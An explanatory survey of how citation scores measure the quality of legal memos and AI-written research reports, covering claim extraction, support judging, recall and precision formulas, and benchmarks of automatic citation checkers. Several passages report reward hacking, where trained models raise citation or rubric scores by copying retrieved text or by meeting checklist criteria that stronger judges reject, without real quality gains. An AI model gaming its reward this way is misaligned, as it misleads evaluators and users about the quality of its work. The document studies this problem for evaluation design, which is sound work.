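# Citation and attribution checking as a measure of research and legal-drafting quality

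## What a citation score measures and why it stands in for quality

A citation score is any number computed from whether a document's citations exist and whether they support the claims attached to them. A claim here is a single statement that can be true or false and may need a source. Evaluators apply these scores mainly to legal memos and research reports. In a legal memo, a lawyer explains the law on a client's question and what the client should do about it. In a research report, the writer combines many sources to answer an open question. "Deep research" systems, AI products that search, read and write over many steps, now produce such reports on request.

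Research and legal documents have no answer key. Evaluators therefore check the citations, which can be looked up, and treat the result as a sign of the quality of the work. This makes the citation score a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the quality evaluators care about.

### Why memos and reports are hard to grade

No answer key can list every acceptable written answer to a legal question, as law examiners knew long before AI. This is the starting point of *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of how people and machines grade such answers. German examination law forbids examiners to mark a defensible, consistently argued solution as wrong. Multiple-choice questions avoid the difficulty but test something else. In one experiment that *SoK* reports, help from GPT-4 raised law students' multiple-choice results by 29 percentile points but did not improve their essays. Court outcomes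 don't reliably measure quality either. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a strong brief can lose on bad facts, while a weak one can win because the law clearly favours its side.

That leaves expert readers, who are slow. Yang and colleagues' attorneys spent about 242 hours, worth roughly $48,500, judging AI-written answers to 30 legal tasks. Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026) needed about four attorney-hours to build each of the 413 research questions in *Legal Research Bench*. They kept only questions whose answers attorneys could agree on, which rules out much of legal strategy and drafting. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), experts took 45 to 50 minutes to read and rank three research reports on one question.

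The experts also disagree with each other. In a 1968 study that Nagl cites, 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide, and a single professor's grades had a reliability of .58, where 1 means perfect consistency. On a German mock exam, the highest and lowest grades for the same script differed by an average of 6.47 points on an 18-point scale. Hwang and colleagues' experts agreed in 55% of cases.

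The average of all 17 professors' grades had a reliability of .96, so quality is not only a matter of taste, and a large enough panel does produce a stable grade. Convening such a panel for every memo is impractical, but narrower questions also seem to help. Drozdov and colleagues' attorneys agreed on about 83% of yes-or-no items, such as whether an answer states a particular rule. The studies measure agreement differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests using small, checkable questions, such as whether a page supports a sentence.

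### Why training needs a cheap score

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by repeating that prediction. This does not guarantee that a plausible case name belongs to a real case. Developers reduce the risk with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system finds documents relevant to the question and the model then writes its answer with those documents included in its input. Errors can enter at either step. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) note in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers, that citations do not come automatically. Developers have to add a mechanism that ties each statement to a retrieved source.

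Many developers then train the model further by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a grader gives each answer a score, called the reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. The reward is easy to compute in mathematics and programming, because a program can compare the answer with the known one or run the code. Lv, Zhou and colleagues observe in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) that long reports offer no such verifiable signal, and that having experts write grading criteria for every query is impractical at scale.

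Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained a fairly small research model for 4,000 steps, with 32 prompts per step and 8 answers per prompt, which makes 1,024,000 answers to grade. Hwang and colleagues' experts took about a quarter of an hour per report. At that pace, the grading alone would take about 256,000 hours, or well over a hundred working years, whereas the whole training run lasted 70 days. The grader was another language model, as is now usual. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* that whoever designs the criteria for such a grader is in effect designing the goal of the training.

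### The ladder of questions

A reader can ask eight questions about a citation and the document around it. This table lists them roughly in order of the expertise they need, from least to most.

| Question | What a checker needs | Part of a typical citation score? |
|---|---|---|
| Existence: is there such a source? | A database or a working link | Yes |
| Identity: do the name, reference and page belong together? | The source's record | Usually |
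| Content: is the reported statement really in the passage? | The passage | Yes |
| Support: could a reader conclude from the passage that the claim holds? | The passage and the claim, side by side | Yes |
| Authority: does the source carry weight, and is it current? | Its standing and later history | Seldom |
| Relevance: is it the source that matters for this question? | Knowledge of the field | Only as a check on topic |
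| Completeness: are all the necessary sources there? | Knowledge of what is missing | No |
| Argument: does the conclusion follow? | Expert reasoning | No |

The line between existence and identity is not always clear, so a score needs a rule for where to draw it. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, a 2026 paper, provides one. A citation to a real work with the wrong year or venue counts as real, with a clerical error. A real title attached to a different work's authors counts as a fabricated citation, because no work has that combination of title and authors. In law, the most common clerical detail is the pinpoint citation, which gives the exact page or paragraph relied on.

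A citation can point to a real source that does not support the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a set of unsolved biomedical questions for AI agents, checks existence and support separately. Nearly all the citations from the model DeepSeek-V4 existed, but of 3,342 real ones, only 41% fully supported the claim, while 46% partly supported it and 13% led to the wrong paper. The model that judged support read only titles and abstracts, so some of the partial cases might have been rated higher against the full text.

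The gap between content and support is subtler, and *LegalCiteTrust* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal research reports, scores the two separately. Suppose the court in Case A held that a landlord must give a *home* tenant thirty days' notice. If a lawyer reports that holding accurately but relies on it for a shop tenant, the citation's content is correct but the case doesn't support the claim. *Understanding before verifying* (2026), which deals with scientific papers, treats an unrelated or contradicting source as a major error and a claim that goes further than its source as a minor one. The lawyer's error would be minor on that scale, even though it decides the shop tenant's case.

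A citation score mostly does not measure authority. In 2024, Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* described a commercial legal tool that presented the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions as good law, meaning law that no later decision or statute has displaced. The US Supreme Court had overruled the test in 2022. A citation to the older decision would still pass on existence, content and support, because the decision does contain the test. A support judge is a model that reads a claim and a cited passage and decides whether the passage supports the claim. It cannot catch this error unless someone also supplies the later history.

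The relevance check in Leung and colleagues' scoring tests only whether the source is on the claim's topic, not whether a specialist would have based the answer on it. Evaluators need a separate measure for completeness. The benchmark that Hwang and colleagues examined averages four scores. Two of them are citation recall, the share of claims that their sources fully support, and citation precision, the share of citations that contribute support. The other two measure how many of the necessary points a report covers and how much of the report addresses the question. *ReportLogic* (2026) relied on human readers to assess the argument itself, at about $28 per comparison of two reports. Schreieder and colleagues also keep citation and correctness separate in their survey, and advise evaluators to always measure correctness.

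### The case for the proxy

The argument for scoring citations anyway starts with the fact that checking a citation takes far less skill than writing the document. In an example from Leung and colleagues, a report describes the Taylor series, a tool of calculus, as a finite sum and cites a textbook. Someone who could never have written the report can open the textbook, find the word "infinite", and fail the citation. Cheap models can do much of this work too, although none of the eight that Leung and colleagues compared as judges was close to perfect. The small GPT-5-mini was better than Claude Opus 4.6 at recognising on-topic sources, for less than a twentieth of the cost. On factual support, the differences among all eight were within statistical noise.

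The checks also test whether sources support the claims that cite them, which good work requires. A court will not take a lawyer's word for a rule, and a scientist has no reason to believe a finding that does not appear in its cited source. Drozdov and colleagues apply this requirement in their grading by failing the whole answer if one link among the cited authorities is invalid, however good the rest is.

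Verified citations also help everyone who reads the document afterwards. A reader needs to know that Case A exists and what the court held in it before asking whether it is still good law or whether Case B would have been the better choice. *OpenBioRQ* describes the citation as the audit trail a reader follows, and a link to the wrong paper breaks that trail even where the answer is sound. If a machine has already checked that the cited cases exist and what they held, a senior lawyer can spend a scarce hour on authority, completeness and argument. On this view, a citation score is useful without being equal to quality, because checking citations removes one class of failures with little effort and leaves the rest in a form that an expert can inspect.

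### Where the proxy and the goal come apart

Accurate citations are necessary for a good legal memo, but they are not sufficient. Suppose a shop owner asks two lawyers whether to sue a supplier over faulty goods delivered three years ago. The first lawyer cites four real authorities, describes each correctly, draws only conclusions they support, and advises her to sue. But he overlooks Statute C, which bars such claims after two years. The second lawyer finds Statute C and advises her not to sue, but one of her four citations gives page 41 for a passage of Case A that is on page 14. A strict checker would score the first memo 100% and the second 75%, even though the first leads the client into a hopeless lawsuit and an assistant can correct the second in a minute. The example also limits the sense in which accurate citations are necessary, since a finished memo needs correct page numbers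 but correct advice does not.

Both lawyers have counterparts in the data. Of the seven systems that Li and colleagues ranked, the legal product Farui scored highest for trustworthy citations, at 0.91 out of 1, but only 0.40 for covering the required issues, less than half the score of any other system. This case is extreme because Farui's reports were sparse, and a system that cites little has fewer chances to make a citation error. Drozdov and colleagues found the opposite pattern in 4.3% of runs, which met every criterion the attorneys had set and failed only on a bad link.

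Such mismatches matter more once the score becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, quote the familiar version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", and work out when it holds. Write G for the goal, M for the measure and ξ for the discrepancy between them, so that

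G = M + ξ.

Optimisation then means keeping only the cases in which M exceeds a threshold, and raising that threshold. Since M = G − ξ, a document can pass a high threshold by being very good or by having a large discrepancy in its favour. Which kind of document dominates depends on the "tail" of the distribution of ξ, meaning how common extreme discrepancies are. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes the main outcomes. If the law does not apply, the goal keeps rising towards its maximum along with the measure. In the weak form the goal stops rising short of its maximum, and in the strong form it falls towards its minimum. For a citation score, ξ contains everything in the lower half of the table: authority, relevance, completeness and argument.

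*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, taken from David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, and the causal one fits citations closely. Among human lawyers, accurate citations probably go with sound analysis because both come from diligence. A training procedure that rewards citations directly can produce them without the diligence, and the correlation that made the score informative then disappears. Through the extremal mechanism, the score may also remain a good proxy under mild optimisation but fail under strong optimisation, with little warning in between.

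Experiments with checklist scores, which are closely related to citation scores, show that a score can rise without a matching gain in quality. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, for meeting checklists of criteria on medical and scientific questions. With a weak model as grader, the reward climbed steeply while the score from a panel of three stronger models levelled off. On the medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65%. A better grader held that share at 15 to 21%. Even then, judges who compared the answers without the checklist preferred those the model gave before training, so more accurate grading did not make up for important things the checklist left out. These were general checklists, so the result applies to citations only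 by analogy, but *DR Tulu* had to guard against a similar problem with citations, in which answers copy retrieved text word for word and so raise citation precision without adding any analysis.

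## How to score a document's citations, step by step

An evaluator splits the document into claims, decides which of them need a source, matches each citation to a real document, fetches the cited passage, judges whether it supports the claim, and combines the judgments into a score. Each step allows more than one reasonable choice, and the same memo can score 0.72 or 1.00 depending on those choices. A score therefore means little unless readers know the rules used to compute it.

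### Splitting the text into claims

The simplest unit to score is the sentence. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) uses it in ALCE, a benchmark whose definitions other evaluators still use. A program can find sentences easily, and two evaluators will get nearly the same list. But a sentence can hold several claims. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) gives the example "Cups can be made of glass or plastic", where a writer might cite one source for glass and another for plastic. It also notes that a citation after two statements may cover both or only the last.

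Evaluators can therefore split sentences further. In Deng, Wang and colleagues' *WebCiteS* (2024), a dataset of Chinese search summaries, the average sentence contains 1.62 smaller claims. Smaller claims show which part of a sentence lacks support, but there is no natural place to stop splitting. Metropolitansky and Larson's *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) gives the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which can be split into one claim per state and then into still smaller claims, including "California exists". Such trivial claims nearly always pass, so splitting very finely can inflate a score.

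Splitting can also remove context that a claim needs. In another of their examples, John Smith supports government regulations during a podcast about electric vehicles. If the extracted claim is only "John Smith supports government regulations", a checker may find that he opposes regulation in healthcare and mark the claim false. Metropolitansky and Larson propose putting the missing context back and seeing whether the verdict changes. If it doesn't, the omission was harmless. They also require that the original sentence imply each extracted claim, and that the claims together cover everything verifiable in the text. Their extraction tool drops a sentence if readers could not agree on what it means. This avoids checking the wrong claim, but it also leaves a vaguely written document with fewer claims that can fail.

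Keeping all the context inside the claim also means that one wrong detail gives the whole claim a score of zero. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) avoids this by counting the core statement as one unit and each qualifier as another. In its example, "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments", a wrong year loses one unit out of three. On 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, the resulting scores differed from human ones by 0.082 on average, slightly less than the 0.090 for a method that scored each claim whole.

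Another option is to check the small pieces but show the judge the full claim each time. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) tried this for fact-checking, and also supports the view that neither very small nor very large units are ideal. The order of steps matters too. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) compared automatic splits with 635 human ones and got the best match by working sentence by sentence and restoring the context in a separate step before splitting. For a legal memo, this suggests splitting compound sentences but keeping every party, date and condition inside the claim, because "a tenant must receive thirty days' notice" and "a home tenant must receive thirty days' notice" are different rules.

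### Deciding which claims need a source

Liu, Zhang and Liang require a source for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. They exempt little more than statements a system makes about itself and questions it puts to the user. ALCE is slightly stricter and counts every sentence.

That works for short answers, but reports and memos also contain transitions, summaries and reasoning. *ReportBench* (2025) uses a model to list the uncited factual claims in a report, leaving out opinion, analysis and common knowledge. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) takes a sample of sentences and discards those that a model classifies as needing no citation. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), an uncited claim scores 0 for recall if the judge marks it as needing a source, and 1 if not. But exempting analysis is risky in law, because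 a sentence that looks like reasoning, such as "The clause is therefore void", may rest on a rule that the memo never states or cites.

Fixed rules are more predictable than a model's opinion. Deng and colleagues exempt an uncited sentence only if the cited sentences in the rest of the summary imply it, as they usually do for an introduction or conclusion. They don't count other uncited sentences as support, because then two sentences that repeat each other could both be exempt. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2024) uses a looser rule, which exempts any uncited sentence that the retrieved passages don't support. The rule is meant for harmless remarks such as "Humans can walk but cannot fly", but it also exempts invented facts, because the retrieved passages don't support those either.

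Some scores leave out uncited claims. The citation check in *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) extracts only statements that come with a web address, merges duplicates, and checks whether each cited page supports its statement. It reports the share of statement-page pairs that pass and the average number of supported citations per task. A report with three well-cited statements and fifty uncited ones could score very well on the share, so the count is also useful.

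Writers also often put one citation at the end of several sentences. If a sentence has no citation, Deng and colleagues assign it the nearest one that follows. *AstaBench* (2025), a suite of tests for scientific AI agents, likewise instructs its judge that consecutive sentences can share citations. Both rules follow normal academic practice, but they leave some uncertainty about which sentences the writer meant the citation to cover.

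### Finding the document and the passage

The evaluator next matches each citation to an actual document. Evaluators can easily skip this step when they focus on whether sources support the claims. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) notes that existing benchmarks for deep research systems do not verify that the cited web addresses exist. It makes sense to record fabricated citations separately from unsupported ones because they need different repairs. The writer may only need to reword the claim to fix an unsupported citation, but a fabricated one has no source to go back to.

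A failed download does not prove fabrication, since the document may be behind a paywall. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark that compares research reports, tells its judge not to treat a failed download as a contradiction and provides the label "insufficient material". The evaluator still has to decide how that label affects the score. Counting inaccessible sources as failures penalizes a lawyer for using a subscription database, while leaving them out rewards citations that nobody can open. Reporting their number separately avoids both problems. *AstaBench* is more lenient and tells its judge to count a reference as supporting if only the title is available and it suggests that the paper is probably relevant. This rule checks the paper's topic but not whether the paper supports the claim.

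The evaluator must also choose how much text to give the judge. In Schreieder and colleagues' survey, 43% of studies cited whole documents, 40% paragraphs and 12% single sentences. Gao and colleagues cut their sources into 100-word passages, partly because people can check short passages more easily. Checking against the whole document is fairer to a claim that summarises a long argument, but it can miss a wrong page number. The lawyer's citation to page 41 of Case A for a passage on page 14 passes a check against the whole judgment but fails one against the cited page. Legal evaluators can run both checks to avoid mistaking a wrong page number for a misreading of the case.

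### Judging support

The usual definition of support comes from Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, who call it "attributable to identified sources". Let s be a claim and P the passages cited for it. The claim is attributable to P if an ordinary reader would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, to the sentence

"According to P, s."

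The claim must first make sense on its own. "He was 25 years old" does not, so the evaluator uses the surrounding text to expand it to "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". If the cited passage says Harrison was born in February 1943 and the album came out in November 1968, the claim is attributable even though the passage never gives his age, because the reader can work it out from the dates.

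Support therefore includes simple inference, though it is not always clear how much. In another example from Rashkin and colleagues, a source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy. A lawyer and a layperson would differ in the same way over what a judgment implies. To limit the problem, Rashkin and colleagues instructed annotators to assume nothing beyond the text. Annotators also had to decide whether they understood the output before they saw the source, since the source might have helped them fill in gaps the writer left. The verdict was all or nothing, so an output failed if even one detail was slightly changed.

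A yes-or-no verdict is easy to average but says little about what went wrong. Liu, Zhang and Liang therefore distinguish full, partial and no support. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models*, sort citations by the kind of error instead:

- A claim is *attributable* if the source fully supports it.
- It is *contradictory* if it conflicts with the source. In their example, a search engine put Germany's unemployment rate for 2020 at 4.31%, while the page it cited gave 3.81%.
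- It is *extrapolatory* if the source doesn't contain enough information to decide. The same search engine cited a page for a California petrol price of $6.34, but the quoted passage gave only the national average and the number of states above $5.

Contradictory and extrapolatory claims both score zero in a standard citation score, but a reader should treat them differently. The German figure, which its source contradicts, needs correcting unless the source is wrong, while the extrapolatory California price may be right and only need a better source. Some evaluators divide the labels further. *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (2024) separates insufficient sources from irrelevant ones, and *CompareDR* has separate labels for partial support and for claims with no citation. Finer labels help whoever repairs the document, but they also give judges more borderline cases to disagree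 about.

None of these labels shows whether a claim is true. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave source quality to other measures. Suppose a blog misreports the two-year limit in Statute C as three years. A memo that cites the blog for a three-year limit is fully attributable but false, while one that cites it for the correct limit contradicts its source but is true. *CompareDR* handles this with separate verdicts on the citation and the fact. The judge may use extra sources for the verdict on the fact, but not for the verdict on the citation.

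The judge can be a general language model or an entailment model, which is a program trained on pairs of texts to decide whether the second follows from the first. Gao and colleagues used an entailment model with 11 billion parameters that anyone can download, so other researchers can repeat the measurement exactly. It returns only 1 or 0 and cannot recognise partial support. In 2023 they tried using ChatGPT to detect partial support, with poor results. Newer language models can follow detailed instructions, use several labels and explain their verdicts, so many recent evaluators prefer them. Metropolitansky and Larson tested both kinds on whether 80 extracted claims followed from their original sentences. GPT-4o disagreed with the human labels 5 times, and the better of two entailment set-ups disagreed 12 times. But a language model's instructions become part of the definition of the score,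 and a commercial provider can change or withdraw the model.

### Recall, precision and F1

Gao and colleagues turn these verdicts into two numbers. Let φ(P, s) be 1 if the passages P support the claim s, and 0 otherwise. Let C be the set of citations for the claim. Then

recall of a claim = 1 if C is not empty and φ(C, s) = 1; otherwise 0.

The judge reads all the cited passages together, so two sources can each support half of a claim. Citation recall is the average of the judge's scores over all claims.

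Precision looks at each citation c separately. A citation is irrelevant if

φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1.

A citation is irrelevant if it does not support the claim alone and removing it does not change whether the claim is supported. A citation scores 1 if its claim has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. Citation precision is the average of these scores over all citations.

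Suppose a claim about notice periods has three citations. Case A supports the first half, Case B supports the second half, and Case D is about something else. Removing either Case A or Case B would leave half the claim unsupported, so both count. Case D is irrelevant because the other two fully support the claim without it. Citations count only if together they fully support the claim. If they don't, the remaining citations normally still fail to support it after one is removed. Without this requirement, the test would therefore find none of them irrelevant and give them all full marks.

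An extra source counts if it supports the whole claim by itself. Gao and colleagues intended this because writers often add sources for credibility, and readers may welcome them on important points such as medical advice.

Each number guards against a weakness of the other. A document that cited every page on the internet for every sentence would have high recall and very low precision, as Liu, Zhang and Liang observe. A document with one perfect citation and ninety-nine uncited claims would have the reverse. They combine the two in a harmonic mean,

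F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which stays close to the lower number when the two are far apart.

These definitions date from 2023 but remain in use. *Wyvern* (2026), a system that writes reports from several kinds of media, applies the same recall and precision formulas to its output. Schreieder and colleagues found 300 metrics in the literature, but ALCE was one of only two evaluation frameworks that more than one study had used.

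### A memo of ten claims

Suppose a legal memo makes 10 claims, all of which need a source, and contains 12 citations. Claims 1 to 7 are fully supported and have 9 citations between them, all of which contribute. Claims 8, 9 and 10 are not fully supported and have one citation each. These 3 citations are idle, since under ALCE's rule no citation can score if its claim fails. The results are

recall = 7/10 = 0.70
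precision = 9/12 = 0.75
F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.70 / (0.75 + 0.70) ≈ 0.72.

Claim 8 is "A landlord must give a home tenant thirty days' notice, and the notice must be in writing." It cites Case A, which requires thirty days' notice but does not mention written notice. Claims 9 and 10 have no support. The table gives the memo's scores under different rules. For the last two rows, the lawyer has also deleted the three idle citations without changing any sentences.

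| Rule | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 7/10 = 0.70 | 9/12 = 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Precision averaged claim by claim | 7/10 = 0.70 | 7/10 = 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Claim 8 split in two | 8/11 = 0.73 | 10/13 = 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Half credit for claim 8 | 7.5/10 = 0.75 | 10/12 = 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Idle citations deleted, uncited claims counted | 7/10 = 0.70 | 9/9 = 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Idle citations deleted, unsupported uncited claims exempt | 7/7 = 1.00 | 9/9 = 1.00 | 1.00 |

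Averaging precision claim by claim, as in the benchmark that Hwang and colleagues examined, gives every claim equal weight, no matter how many citations it has. This lowers precision here because the supported claims have more citations each than the unsupported ones.

Splitting claim 8 separates the thirty days, which Case A supports, from the writing requirement, which it doesn't. The memo now has 11 claims, and 8 of them pass. Both halves keep the citation, so there are 13 pairs of claim and citation, and 10 of them contribute. Splitting can also lower recall, which would have fallen to 7/11, or 0.64, if the evaluator had instead split claim 9 into two unsupported halves.

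The half-credit row follows the scoring in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). A partly supported claim earns 0.5 for recall, and any citation with relevant information counts towards precision. This gives more credit to near misses, but a legal rule that is only partly supported can be useless to a client. If claims 9 and 10 were also half supported, recall would rise to 0.85 and precision to 1.00, for an F1 of about 0.92, although three of the ten claims would still go beyond their sources.

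The last two rows matter most for designing a score. Deleting the idle citations makes precision perfect but leaves the memo just as unreliable. Under ALCE, the three claims still count as recall failures. If the retrieved passages don't support the claims, Qian and colleagues' rule excludes them from the calculation and the memo gets full marks. Deng and colleagues' rule would include them, because the memo's cited sentences don't imply them.

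### Later variants of precision and citation size

ALCE's precision measure can mark a needed citation as irrelevant when another citation supports the same part of the claim, a flaw that Gao and colleagues describe themselves. In the claim about notice periods, suppose that Case D, like Case A, supports the first half. The judge can remove either case without losing support, so both count as irrelevant, even though the claim needs one of them. Liu, Zhang and Liang avoid this by having people identify partial support directly. They count a partly supporting citation if the citations together support the claim in full and no single one does so alone.

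Qian and colleagues do something similar automatically. They count a citation as relevant if it supports the claim alone, or if adding it to some insufficient group of the other citations makes that group sufficient. Case A now counts, because Case B is insufficient alone but sufficient with Case A. Case D counts for the same reason. For GPT-3.5-turbo's answers to everyday questions from Reddit, precision rose from 25% to 47% under this rule, while recall rose only from 23% to 25%. On a different dataset, precision was lower under the new rule for all six fine-tuned models, which is hard to explain from the definitions alone. Qian and colleagues report scores under both rules and do not claim that theirs is always better. Their rule seems to suit legal writing better, because lawyers routinely cite several authorities for one point.

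Papers can also use the same name for different measures. Deng and colleagues define "citation recall" as the share of all available supporting sources that a sentence cites, so a sentence that cites one fully supporting source scores only 0.5 if it omits a second source that also supports it. Under ALCE's definition, the same sentence scores 1.

The size of the cited passage also affects the score. Wang and colleagues divided long documents into chunks of 1 to 32 sentences and had four models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, cite the chunks. The researchers compared only statements that cited similar amounts of text. F1 was lowest with chunks of one or two sentences and usually peaked at four to eight. For Llama-70B statements that cited 8 to 15 sentences in total, F1 rose from 0.37 with single-sentence chunks to 0.67 with eight-sentence chunks. The correctness of the answers barely changed.

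Chunk size even changed how the models ranked. On statements that cited 16 to 31 sentences, Llama-8B scored 0.54 with two-sentence chunks, ahead of Llama-70B at 0.40 and GPT-OSS-120B at 0.39. With four-sentence chunks, both larger models scored higher than Llama-8B.

Part of this pattern may come from the metric. A chunk counts as precise if it contains anything relevant, and longer chunks are more likely to. Wang and colleagues respond that recall, which the judge scores on all the cited text together, doesn't benefit from this leniency, and that it still peaked before the largest chunk size in 15 of 16 comparisons. This is good evidence that very large chunks do harm, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement from one-sentence to four-sentence chunks is real, because much of that improvement is in precision.

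Wang and colleagues found that when models cited 8 to 15 single sentences for a statement, only 30 to 39% of those sentences were relevant. A reader would have to look up about nine scattered sentences, most of them irrelevant, where one well-chosen paragraph might have been enough. People usually favor short citations because they are faster to check, but the study did not measure checking time.

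## How far automatic citation checkers can be trusted

The formulas for citation recall and precision treat every verdict on a citation as correct. In practice, a program usually gives the verdicts, and it may miss a bad citation or flag a good one. In tests from 2026, the best checkers caught nearly all fabricated citations. They did much worse when the case was real but the page was wrong, and many of them also flagged more than one in ten good citations.

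Studies of checkers also use "recall" and "precision", but to describe the checker rather than the document. A checker's recall is the share of bad citations it catches, and its precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

### Planted errors in legal briefs

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested citation checkers on LePhantomCite, a benchmark of 1,300 short legal texts. They took 1,000 of the texts from 245 US federal appeals court briefs dated 2012 to 2021, before chatbots could have written them, and planted errors in half of these texts. The other 300 are statements by language models about what a real case decided. The researchers checked them in Westlaw, a subscription database of US law, and found only 42 correct. Altogether, 1,107 of the benchmark's 4,499 citations contain an error.

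The errors follow mistakes from real court filings:

- A *non-existent citation* leads to no case at all.
- A *case name mismatch* joins the name of one real case to the reference of another.
- An *incorrect pincite* gives the wrong page of the right case. ("Pincite" is American shorthand for a pinpoint citation.)
- A *verbatim misquote* changes a word or two inside quotation marks, such as "carve-outs" to "exclusions".
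- A *content misrepresentation* credits a real case with something it did not decide.

The checker is a language model working as an agent, with up to 30 steps for each text. It keeps a record that marks every citation, quotation and legal point as correct, hallucinated or pending. At each step it can look up a citation in CourtListener (a free database of US court opinions), search CourtListener or the web by keyword, open an opinion, or search and read its text. It can also take notes or reason without a tool. The researchers ran five models with and without this set-up. They also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, with Claude Opus 4.8. The table gives some results on the 390 test texts.

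| Checker | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, agent | 84.4% | 40.8% | 55.0% |
| GPT-5, no tools | 58.2% | 36.9% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, agent | 65.0% | 28.9% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, agent | 66.9% | 16.9% | 27.0% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% | 68.8% |

GPT-5 caught the most errors, but about six in ten of its flags were false. Only about one in four of Claude Code's flags were false, though it missed more than a third of the errors. The better choice depends on how the flags are used. A law firm that has someone check each flag might prefer GPT-5, while a court that returned flagged briefs automatically would need at least Claude Code's precision. Both would probably be less precise on ordinary briefs, which likely have a lower error rate than the benchmark, where nearly a quarter of the citations contain an error.

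Recall also varies greatly by type of error:

| Error | GPT-5, agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 100.0% | 93.5% | 100.0% |
| Case name mismatch | 100.0% | 83.8% | 100.0% |
| Verbatim misquote | 95.2% | 71.7% | 78.6% |
| Content misrepresentation | 83.2% | 66.4% | 60.3% |
| Incorrect pincite | 52.8% | 3.6% | 18.9% |

The perfect scores on non-existent citations probably overstate the checkers' ability to detect invented cases. The researchers used law reports that don't exist, such as a fourth series of the *California Reporter*, so a model could reject some of the citations without searching. An invented case in a real series would be harder to rule out. The misquotes keep the meaning of the original, so missing one usually does less harm than missing a misrepresentation. GPT-5 missed about one misrepresentation in six.

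Some of GPT-5's failures had little to do with law. It reached the 30-step limit on 29.5% of the texts, and running out of steps explained 36.7% of the misses the researchers analysed. Another 30.6% came from unreliable behaviour, such as stopping before it had checked every citation. It also ran at least one redundant search in 52.3% of the texts. A higher step limit and better software should fix part of this. But the texts are short, with a median of two citations, while the longest brief the researchers collected has more than 1,000.

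GPT-5 also found more than ten mistakes that the original lawyers had made, including "Plyer v. Doe" for the Supreme Court case *Plyler v. Doe*. The researchers had labeled these as correct and had to relabel them.

### Why a missing record proves little

No free database of US law is complete, so a failed lookup doesn't prove that a citation is fake. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, writes that database lookup "largely solves the fake citation problem", but that would be true only of a complete database. The LePhantomCite test texts contain 132 genuine citations that CourtListener can't find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinated, GPT-5 25.0%, and Claude Code 10.9%. The weaker models seem to have treated a missing record as proof of fabrication. CourtListener also had no match for about a tenth of the 27,949 distinct citations in the briefs that Liu and colleagues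 collected. Most of the unmatched citations use reference numbers from Westlaw or its competitor Lexis.

A better checker searches other sources before deciding that a missing citation is fabricated. GPT-5 could not find *Walters v. Benedict College* in CourtListener, for example, but a web search found a federal court document that cites the same case under the same number. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the missing citations through other sources and left 33 as pending. Claude Code often searched for the opinion itself, but finding an opinion confirms only that the case exists, not that the reference number belongs to it. Pending citations should get a label like *CompareDR*'s "insufficient material" rather than be counted as fabrications.

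Page numbers cause more trouble. Of the opinions the agents retrieved, 19.9% had no usable text or no page numbers, because the official pagination often comes from commercial publishers. In one case, GPT-5 confirmed that a Supreme Court opinion contained the phrase "institutional costs" but could not tell whether it was on the cited page. A checker with a Westlaw subscription could have checked the page. But commercial databases can cost up to $100 per query, and the federal courts' own system charges by the page. Canada has a free national database with nearly complete coverage since 2001, so the same checker might do much better there. Two checkers are only comparable if they have access to the same sources.

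The same difficulty arises with research papers. The judge in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* searched the web for each reference, but its searches got worse during the study, and it then failed to confirm some real works. The study therefore treats the fabrication rates from that period as upper bounds.

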